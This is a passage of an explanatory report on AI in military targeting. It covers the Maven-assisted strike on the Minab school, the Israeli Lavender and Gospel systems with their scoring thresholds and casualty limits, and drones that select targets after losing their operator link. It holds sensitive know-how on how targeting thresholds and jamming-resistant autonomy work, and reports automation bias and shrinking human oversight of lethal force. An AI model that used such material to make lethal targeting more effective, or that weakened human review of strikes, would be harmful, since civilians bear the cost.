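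This calculation is only illustrative. Central Command did not run the war with 20 people, and it has many DIA analysts on its staff. Planners also did much of the work before the first day. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites, and American planners had been compiling targets in Iran for decades. A Tomahawk cruise missile fired in the first hour could therefore be aimed at a building identified long before the war, rather than one found 86 seconds earlier.

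For prepared targets, it is more useful to ask how much time staff had to recheck old entries. One extra staff-hour for each of 1,000 targets would occupy about 83 analysts for one 12-hour shift. That seems feasible for a major command with several weeks' notice, although a proper review of some sites would take much longer than an hour. But planners also increased the workload by adding hundreds of new locations in the final weeks. Three people familiar with American vetting told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked.

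### The strike on the school in Minab

The American list included a two-storey building in Minab, a town in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. The building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the two, and the building became the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. Watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that the school also had a website and had been online for years.

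An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool not linked to the official target database. Other staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its entry. Senator Kaine (2026) complained in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

Shortly before the war, senior officers received more general warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", three sources told CNN, according to Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*. Two said that commanders went ahead out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the lists. As far as the public accounts show, these warnings concerned the age of the data and did not identify the building as a school.

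Saturday 28 February was a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and when the news reached Minab, teachers started calling parents to collect their children. State media announced the closure of all schools at 10:15, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an Associated Press investigation. The provincial governor put the attack at about 10:45, but a father who survived it said he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit, followed by two more blasts within five or ten seconds. By noon, videos of smoke over the town were circulating online.

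Satellite images show signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles hit the school, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Associated Press could not verify the number. A video geolocated by the investigative group Bellingcat shows a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door, and Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to operate that missile.

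Death counts differ partly because Iran restricted foreign journalists and shut down the internet. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives the highest of the main figures, which came from Iranian state media.

| Who counted | Reported in | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian officials, in March | The New York Times | At least 175 | Most of the dead |
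| Iranian state media | The Philadelphia Inquirer | 168 | No figure |
| Airwars, a group in London that tracks conflicts | The Philadelphia Inquirer | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
| UN fact-finding mission | EconoTimes | 157 | 123 |
| Newsweek | O'Connor | 156 | 120 |

State media figures give 168 both as the total and as the number of children, so one may be a garbled version of the other. Airwars has the firmest basis for its count because it spent months establishing the names of 157 people: 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, 26 of whom worked at the school.

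### Official replies and the Pentagon inquiry

President Trump said in March that Iran had carried out the strike. In late June he still said "I don't think it was us", but in July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause. Hegseth has said that the United States never targets civilians and has otherwise referred to the continuing investigation.

The military reached its own conclusions much earlier. Within a week of the strike, staff had completed the first two stages of the damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. By 11 March a preliminary inquiry had found that Central Command created the coordinates from outdated DIA data, which still labelled the school as a military target. Investigators did not yet know whether the DIA held newer information or why nobody had checked.

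A general from outside Central Command submitted a report to the command in April, and the command kept it. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. CNN's sources called that omission unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. An American official replied that the independent investigation replaced the third stage, and that the delay came from failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

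According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. It was still unpublished on 26 November. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

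### What part AI played in Minab

The strongest evidence concerns the database. Several news organisations, using different sources, report that the building's entry was out of date and that an analyst's correction never reached it. That mistake was human and dates from about seven years before the war. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, whatever Maven did later.

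The evidence about Maven's role is weaker. Bloomberg, citing people involved in the internal review, reported in September that Maven had recommended the site for the first day and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. According to Erfan's (2026) summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The sources are anonymous and the review is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check what the software displayed or what the staff understood it to do.

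Officials gave a different account in March, when they told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources also blamed people. Those statements came before investigators had submitted their report, so Bloomberg's later account probably deserves more weight on how staff used Maven. The two accounts are compatible. An analyst's old label could have been the original error, and Maven could have passed it on in a ranked list to staff who assumed the software had checked it, a mistake psychologists would call automation bias.

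It is harder to say whether the school would have survived without Maven. With Maven, building a list of proposed targets took minutes instead of hours, which may have removed a chance for someone to examine the building properly. But earlier reviewers were not under the same time pressure, and they missed it too. Staff cuts are another possible cause. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and that no specialist in civilian harm assessed the site. A former official told the Associated Press that earlier cuts had also stopped work on updating the lists of protected sites, which his office already knew were out of date.

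Software might have prevented the strike. A comparison of old and new satellite images would have shown the fence and the playground, and Albergotti notes that an internet search could have found the school. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, however, it added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that human reviewers have missed. By November the company was stressing civilian protection in its marketing, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely get such features because they rarely ask for them.

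No public evidence connects a language model to the choice of the school, and there is no sign that any software launched the missiles by itself. Cooper said during the campaign that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", and the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final call in Minab. Petraeus is probably right, but that person would have been approving a file that described a naval facility. The Pentagon has not said who gave the approval, whether anyone did the optional vetting first, or how long the approving officer spent on the file.

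## Israeli systems that score people and buildings as targets

A photograph can't show whether a man belongs to the military wing of Hamas, as a recent one could have shown that the building in Minab was a school. Hamas governed Gaza when its fighters attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Israeli officers who served in the war that followed say the army used software to estimate who belonged to the military wing from data on people's phones, contacts and movements, and bombed many of the flagged people in their homes.

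An analyst who doubts Maven's label on a truck can look at the truck. Checking a membership score takes other evidence, such as an intercepted order or an informant's report, because the score rests on indirect signs. Many of these signs also have innocent explanations. In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, intelligence officers said the software sometimes flagged police officers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

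The category of operative is also vague. One of Abraham's sources asked whether it includes someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who has left it. The answer can decide whether soldiers may kill that person. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) point out that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets, but Human Rights Watch (2024) stresses that the laws of war presume people to be civilians.

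### Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?"

Lavender, which dates from 2020, scores how likely each person is to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, according to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise the score, as can frequent changes of phone number or address. +972 Magazine reports that the scores ranged from 1 to 100 and covered almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million people.

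The method is probably positive-unlabelled learning, which *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) explains. Engineers give the software data on a few confirmed militants and many unlabelled people. The software finds features typical of the militants and scores everyone else by how closely they match. The unlabelled group contains undiscovered militants as well as civilians, so engineers can't tell from the training data alone how many civilians the software will flag. To find out, somebody has to check a sample by other means.

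Lavender's scores also depend on the examples used to train it. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training examples. Civilians who communicated in similar ways were then more likely to score highly.

A score has no effect until officers choose a threshold, or cut-off. Everyone above it becomes a proposed target.

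The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) processes satellite images, intercepted communications and social networks to produce the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. One image model searched for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging. Human Rights Watch, drawing on media reports, lists two further kinds of target: the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures that the army hit to shock residents into putting pressure on Hamas. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to the army's target bank. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, while the machine produced 100 a day. The Washington Post's sources describe the Gospel as an umbrella system that takes in estimates from other programs, so the usual division between Lavender for people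 and the Gospel for buildings may be too simple.

"Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of people the army has already marked and alerts an officer when one of these people enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm any other technical details. Tracking a phone is an unreliable way to track its owner, especially in a war, when people lend, swap and lose phones. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

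### The officers' account and the military's denial

Six intelligence officers told +972 how the army used these tools early in the war. The Israeli military rejected much of their account in replies to the magazine and the Guardian. A spokesman also denied the casualty figures in posts that The Washington Times (2024) reported.

| | Officers' testimony | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A system that rates people and marks those above a cut-off | "Simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence |
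| People listed | As many as 37,000 at the peak | No such kill list exists |
| Known errors | About 10% | No figure |
| Human check | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the target was male | An analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful |
| Civilian deaths allowed | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant, and over 100 for some commanders | An individual assessment for each target; no automatic approval at 15 to 20, and no strike on a Hamas member with 100 expected |

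The officers said that the army approved wholesale use of Lavender about two weeks into the war. Staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% had some affiliation with Hamas. From then on, officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind a score. They checked only the target's sex, for instance by listening to a voice, because they believed that the groups' military wings had no women. This check could not catch a man who had been listed by mistake. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

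B. defended the method by saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger do distort judgement, but to support his argument he would need an error rate for officers working without Lavender, and he gave none.

The two accounts conflict less than the table suggests, because the IDF statement mostly describes what directives require, while the officers describe what they did. The officers' testimony also leaves some of the timing unclear. One officer said that mass strikes on junior militants stopped after the first week or two, which is about when others say the army approved wholesale use.

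### What later evidence supports

The military's claim that it has no system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" is the hardest to believe. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. Three people familiar with the systems also described Lavender's scores to the Washington Post. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. How carefully people checked those targets is still disputed.

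The Washington Post's sources partly support +972 on that question. They said that vetting a target from Lavender or the Gospel took from three minutes to five hours, so the 20-second checks were not universal. But at the start of the war, the army cut the human-derived intelligence required to back up a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration, and at times the only requirement was that the target was male. Reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from software or from an analyst.

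The casualty limits have the best support. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for a December 2024 investigation, which Country News summarised, and also reported a limit of 20 civilians. According to Ynetnews, the newspaper traced the change to an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on thousands of locations, including strikes on low-priority Hamas members. The military acknowledged its rules of engagement had changed but said its methods were lawful. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights group that collects soldiers' testimony, puts the limit at about 15 civilians for a low-level member.

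The figures of 37,000 people and 90% accuracy have weaker support, because they rest mainly on +972's anonymous officers. According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the tools served speed more than accuracy, but nobody can fully test the reported claims without access to the systems. In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). That is a much larger group than +972's, but Abraham gathered the testimony in both cases, so the film is not an independent check on his earlier work.

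Lawyers disagree partly because the facts are uncertain. Woodcock and Rehak argued in a June 2026 paper that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the laws of war. Human Rights Watch objects that the algorithm derives its criteria from patterns in the data rather than from the legal definition of a target. The Israeli military replies that the tools have reduced civilian harm and made a human-led process more accurate. If analysts verified each name independently, a score would be little more than a lead for them to investigate, and the legal objection would be much weaker. South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice also raises the question of whether software made crucial bombing decisions.

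### What happens when officers lower the threshold

B. said that on days with too few targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, software scores 30,000 members of an armed group and 1,000,000 civilians. The brackets give the share of all members, or of all civilians, who score above each threshold.

| Cut-off | Members listed | Civilians listed | Civilians as a share of the list |
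|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 18,000 (60%) | 2,000 (0.2%) | 10% |
| 80 | 24,000 (80%) | 10,000 (1%) | 29% |
| 70 | 27,000 (90%) | 40,000 (4%) | 60% |

Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 80 adds 6,000 members and 8,000 civilians. Lowering it further to 70 adds 3,000 members and 30,000 civilians. This second step adds 10% of all members and 3% of all civilians, but civilians outnumber members 33 to 1, so it adds ten civilians for every member.

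An accuracy figure therefore applies only to the cut-off at which it was measured. Staff who sampled the first list would find it 90% correct, but the third would be much less accurate. The same problem affects the figures for Lavender. A 10% error rate across 37,000 people would mean 3,700 mistakes, but B. described 37,000 as the system's peak and said the total depended on where officers set the cut-off. If the army took its sample at a stricter cut-off, the longer list probably contained a larger share of mistakes. The army also checked the sample for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing.

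With the cut-off at 80, the list in the example wrongly includes 10,000 civilians. If a quarter of them are women and the officers catch every one in the 20-second check, 7,500 civilian men remain on the list. Raising the cut-off back to 90 would remove 8,000 civilians, men and women, before any officer looked at a name. It would also drop 6,000 real members, and a commander rather than the software should decide whether that is acceptable.

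### The casualty limit

People also set in advance how many civilians a strike could kill. Suppose three marked men are in their homes, one with 4 civilians, one with 9 and one with 18. A limit of 5 allows a strike on the first house only. A limit of 15 allows strikes on the first two, with 13 civilian deaths expected, and a limit of 20 allows all three, with 31. The approving officer then mainly has to compare the expected civilian deaths from a strike with the limit. B. said that the army cut the limit from 15 to 5 after the first week, which made attacks difficult because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. The army later raised the limit again.

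These limits were high by earlier standards. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, said that in 2014 the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. General Peter Gersten said that in the American-led campaign against Islamic State, the usual limit for a strike on a low-level commander was zero civilian deaths, and that he needed special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike that might kill 15 civilians.

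The laws of war require commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of each attack. If the officers are right that one limit covered all junior militants without a case-by-case review, the army weighed them only once for thousands of attacks. The army also set the limit on the assumption that the target was a militant. If Lavender had misidentified the man in the second house, the strike would kill ten civilians and no militant, but still count as within the limit.

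### Who made the decisions

A cut-off score and a casualty limit together work much like a pre-authorisation for officers to strike any man above the cut-off at home, provided the number of civilians around him is within the limit. Formally, an officer still approved each target. That approval could save a family when an analyst had spent hours on the file, but a 20-second check of the target's sex could rarely change the outcome. Most of the human judgement had gone into setting the two numbers, and into the earlier decision that the army could kill any member of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever his rank.

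Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu pressed the army for more targets, according to an Israeli newspaper account cited by Ben Daniel (2026) in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. At a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff reported strikes on 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000 and was told that the army did not have that many approved. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets.

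Fairly junior people could add names to the home-tracking system. One of +972's sources said he once added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later saw this as a serious decision, and said that senior officers did not make such decisions.

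## Drones and munitions that find targets after launch

A crew may launch a drone before anyone has picked out the vehicle it will hit, whereas an Israeli officer who approved a name from Lavender knew whom the bomb was for before the aircraft released it. Software now often steers the last part of a drone's flight, and in a few weapons it also picks the target. Many of these weapons are loitering munitions, which fly over an area until they find a target, then dive into it and explode.

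### Why jamming moves decisions into the weapon

Ukraine and Russia rely heavily on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video. The pilot needs a radio link until impact. Hills, distance and jamming, which overwhelms the signal with radio noise, can cut that link, and CSIS notes that most drones then fall or drift off course. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025 and came away disillusioned, partly because the drones were so easy to jam.

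A jammer next to the target interferes most at the end of the drone's flight, because radio signals weaken with the square of distance. Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometres from the target and has a transmitter as powerful as the jammer. Halfway there, the drone receives both signals at the same strength. When it is 500 metres from the target and 9,500 metres from the pilot, the jammer's signal is about 360 times stronger (19²). Better antennas and frequency changes help the pilot, but the pilot's signal still weakens relative to the jammer's as the drone approaches the target.

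One remedy for jamming is to steer the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which is immune to it. The cable's weight reduces how much explosive the drone can carry and how long it can fly. The other remedy is a small onboard computer, costing between about $100 and a few hundred dollars, that finishes the attack.

### When the last human decision comes

In the simplest arrangement, lock-on, the pilot finds a vehicle on the video and marks it, and the software then tracks it and steers the drone towards it. Ukrainian software can do this from about 1 kilometre away in combat and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 1 kilometre in 40 seconds, so the pilot's last necessary decision comes about that long before impact.

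For an area search, staff load the weapon with a class of target, such as one model of launcher, and the boundaries of the area. These instructions authorise attacks in advance. While the communications link works, an operator can watch and veto an attack. A munition with no link can run the same search, but nobody can confirm its choice of target, narrow its instructions or cancel them.

| Arrangement | Last necessary human decision | What it covers | Recall |
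|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-on | When the pilot marks the target, usually less than a minute or two before impact | One object, as it looked on the video | Only while the link lasts |
| Area search with a link | At launch | Anything the software takes for the stated class inside the area | Yes, if the operator notices a mistake in time |
| Search without a link | At launch | Anything the software accepts as a target, until it strikes, runs out of fuel or reaches a programmed limit | None |

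Under US definitions, a weapon that locks on to a target chosen by an operator is semi-autonomous. One that searches an area while an operator watches is supervised autonomous, and one that searches without a link to an operator is autonomous. Jamming can cut the link in mid-flight and turn a supervised search into an unsupervised one. The weapon then follows an instruction that someone wrote beforehand, which may be to give up, fly home or carry on.

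### A search area 20 minutes away

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a missile launcher beside a farm and then has to leave. Five minutes later, a commander approves a strike and a crew launches a munition towards the farm, which is 20 minutes' flight away. The munition is meant to attack any launcher of that model in the surrounding area.

The figures below are invented. In this example, the launcher drives at up to 10 metres per second, the chance that it is still in the area halves every ten minutes, and two other large trucks are always there. The software flags 90% of launchers and 10% of other trucks. The last column gives the share of flagged vehicles that would be launchers over many such missions.

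| Time | Age of the sighting | Farthest the launcher could have driven | Chance it is still in the area | Flagged vehicles that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last sighting | 0 minutes | 0 km | 100% | 82% |
| Launch | 5 minutes | 3 km | 71% | 76% |
| Halfway there | 15 minutes | 9 km | 35% | 61% |
| Arrival | 25 minutes | 15 km | 18% | 44% |
| After 10 minutes of searching | 35 minutes | 21 km | 9% | 28% |

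The software is equally accurate in every row. The commander approved a strike in which about three in four flagged vehicles would be launchers, but fewer than half are by the time the munition starts searching. The last row's figure is too high, because finding nothing for ten minutes is evidence that the launcher has gone.

Suppose that, 12 minutes into the flight, another drone films the launcher on a main road six kilometres from the farm. If the munition has a link to the operator, the operator can redirect it or call it off. Otherwise, it flies on to the farm and searches among the vehicles there, including any that arrived after the commander last saw the area.

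A closer launch point, a smaller search area and an earlier time limit would all help. So would choosing fixed targets such as bridges, because a truck may have moved 25 minutes after it was sighted.

### Lock-on in Ukraine and Russia

The best figures on lock-on come from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It estimates that software guiding the final approach raises a drone's success rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%, and reduces the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

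Some of those interviewed sell this software, and CSIS publishes no trial data behind the rates. "Success" is also loosely defined, since Ukrainian forces expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a precise point. Above all, the rate measures whether the drone reached what the pilot marked. If the pilot marks a decoy or an ambulance, the software will reach that just as reliably. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* reports that a Ukrainian pilot known as Mex hit "what appeared to be a Russian tank" about 20 kilometres away and said he could not have done it without the software. He still had to judge from the video that the object was a tank.

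Lock-on has spread quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that Ukraine wanted such drones to make up half of its drone purchases in 2025. According to Axe, large-scale use of lock-on began in 2025 on short-range FPV drones and in spring 2026 on fixed-wing drones, which attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Long-range drones can also navigate without satellite signals by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026).

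Russia has done much the same with the Molniya, a foam-and-plywood drone that first cost about $300. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports about 2,200 launches of one version in September 2025 and basic lock-on in every mass-produced version. After an operator marks a moving shape that stands out from the background, the Molniya's standard software follows it without identifying what it is. If a civilian car passes in front of a marked truck, the software cannot tell them apart by recognising either vehicle.

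### Earlier munitions that searched for themselves

Weapons that search for targets without a pilot predate the present war. From the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself, which Just Security says arguably made it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Harpy's targets were easier to recognise than a camera drone's, because an air-defence radar broadcasts a distinctive signal and few civilian objects emit anything similar. However, the signal carries no information about who is near the radar.

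A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, rejects this conclusion and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. Witnesses alone could hardly settle the dispute, because a drone that lost its link after locking on to a target may look the same from the ground as one that never had a link.

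### The V2U

Russia's V2U, a small loitering munition, is the strongest candidate for an autonomous weapon in regular combat use. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia first deployed it in February 2025. It carries up to 3 kilograms of explosive for 40 to 60 kilometres. Its computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, runs YOLOv5, a freely available program for detecting objects in images. Ukraine's military intelligence agency says the drone can "autonomously search for and select targets", according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

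Accounts of how much these drones can do without an operator seem to contradict one another. Just Security writes that the V2U can reportedly perform the whole kill chain without one. *Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper from mid-2026, states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy on the drone itself, and that Russia has come closest. It later says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems".

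Most of this disagreement is about definitions. CSIS uses "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a person gives the drone a goal, and the drone plans its route, navigates, finds and identifies a target, and decides how to strike. The Pentagon's definition requires only that the weapon select and attack targets by itself. A V2U that follows a preloaded route and attacks the kinds of object it was trained on would meet the Pentagon's definition but not CSIS's. A drone that explodes on arrival also doesn't carry out "the whole kill chain", because it can't assess its own strike.

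The evidence on whether the V2U meets the Pentagon's test comes from wreckage. Drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, so an operator could have been steering them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link. Two of the more sceptical assessments, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* and one by the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, date from June and August 2025, before the later drones appeared. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* also mentions remote control by an operator, which fits the earlier drones.

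If a drone has no modem, nobody steered it at the end of its flight, but that doesn't show it selected a target, since a cruise missile can also fly to fixed coordinates without a link. The evidence of selection is the drones' recognition software and behaviour. In the most striking incident, in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route near a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as autonomous selection by a group, but V2Us may still have carried modems at the time, so a human could have ordered the change.

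The later V2U is probably an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, though most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in stressing the threat. It is less clear how well the V2U tells targets apart. Calibre Defence points out that outsiders don't know what Russia trained it to attack.

### Attacks on Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv

On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone without an antenna killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) quotes a CSIS researcher who considers these the first documented civilian deaths from a self-targeting Russian drone. According to Ukrainian investigators, operators programmed the drone to fly to the station, and near the end of its flight it picked its own aim point, probably the propane tanks. The drone's computer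 was unencrypted, so the investigators could see which kinds of object it was trained to recognise.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the exiled Russian news site's summary of the same findings, adds that the drone was in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones from such attacks, and Nvidia confirmed the computers' model. The finding about the fatal drone itself comes only from the Ukrainian investigators.

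Even if every detail is right, the software decided less than the headlines suggest. Before launch, a person chose to attack a civilian petrol station. The drone crashed into a wall on its way there, so a steering error may have killed these three people, who were apparently not its target. The choice to attack the station was probably the gravest decision in the case, both legally and morally.

By December, Russia was using jet-powered drones with automatic target detection against Kyiv. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) cites an analyst who says that at least 60 attacked the city in daylight within 48 hours, and who believes Russia is using the city to test and calibrate the guidance. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, told the Financial Times that such a drone's standard response to jamming is to keep searching for a target while it has fuel. Under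 another setting, it strikes anywhere, according to Vlasti.net's summary of the interview. Jamming used to be one of the safer ways to defend a city, but it may only change which building these drones hit.

Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July 2026 that Ukraine was also testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets. A Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, has described a one-off test in 2024 in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut, set to destroy everything they met. Two Russian soldiers died, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. He supplies the technology, so his account of how well it worked needs independent confirmation.

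### Swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another instead of each following its own pilot. Companies advertise swarms far more often than armies use them. Since 2021, the Russian firm Kronshtadt has promoted a swarm in which a large drone would direct up to ten small ones, but neither public evidence nor CSIS's Ukrainian military contacts confirm that it has ever been used in combat. In early 2025, swarming in Ukraine was still limited to small experiments.

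V2U drones fly in formations of six or seven, and when air defences hit one, the others scatter and regroup. They seem to do this without radio, perhaps by recognising markings painted on each other's wings, although CSIS says this is an inference from pictures.

The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together in 2017, and in 2020 it showed a truck that launches drones from 48 tubes. These displays are evidence that China can launch and coordinate many drones, but they are little help in judging whether the drones can find a target, how they would cope with jamming, or whether a person would approve each attack.

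The number of munitions matters as much for authorisation as their coordination does, because one approval can release dozens of them, and if they all run the same recognition model, they will tend to make the same mistake.

### American programmes

The Pentagon first tried to buy such weapons in bulk through Replicator, a program it announced in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. In late 2025 the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) replaced Replicator, starting with a budget of $225 million. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for DAWG, about 240 times as much, subject to approval by Congress.

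On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced a further step, an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with some of the powers of a separate armed service. It is meant to bring buying and operating drones together, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. A temporary team called Project Agincourt has a year to set it up. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) gives the timetable:

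- 4 December 2026: guidance to the armed forces, including on careers in robotics
- 31 December 2026: talks with Congress about the command's legal powers
- 7 January 2027: nomination of the first permanent commander
- 1 October 2027: initial operations

A new command of this rank needs legislation. If Congress does not act, the memo says, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

"Autonomous" in these names covers both drones that a pilot flies by remote control and munitions that pick their own targets, so the budget gives little indication of how many of each the Pentagon will buy. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing the link, but operators mostly flew them until the final dive. Just Security interprets current policy as not authorising any fully autonomous weapon for attack, and knows of no report that the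 United States has used one. It adds that the Pentagon has never said so directly. The memo describes the new command's mission in terms of cost, scale and speed of adaptation, and doesn't mention who will select targets.

### The military case and the objections

The first argument for these weapons is that they save soldiers' lives. Drone pilots have become prime targets, and a munition that works without a radio link doesn't require a pilot within radio range. It also requires fewer people. CSIS counts three to six for a single FPV strike, including the pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and the commander who decides to attack. Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia, so it has a strong reason to use fewer people per strike.

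Kramer reports that some experts also argue that recognition software could make weapons safer for civilians. An artillery shell lands where the gunner aimed it even if a bus has just pulled up, whereas a munition with a camera could check for the bus. The argument is good when the alternative is an unguided shell and the software can recognise a bus and abort, but much weaker when the alternative is a pilot watching live video, or when the software has been given only targets to attack and no list of what to avoid.

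Identifying a target is harder than the hit rates suggest. A camera may recognise a truck, but telling whether it is carrying shells or refugees often requires knowing where it came from and who has been seen loading it. Staff can add that context to a fused picture, but a munition has only the images it can take in its last minutes and whatever data someone loaded before launch.

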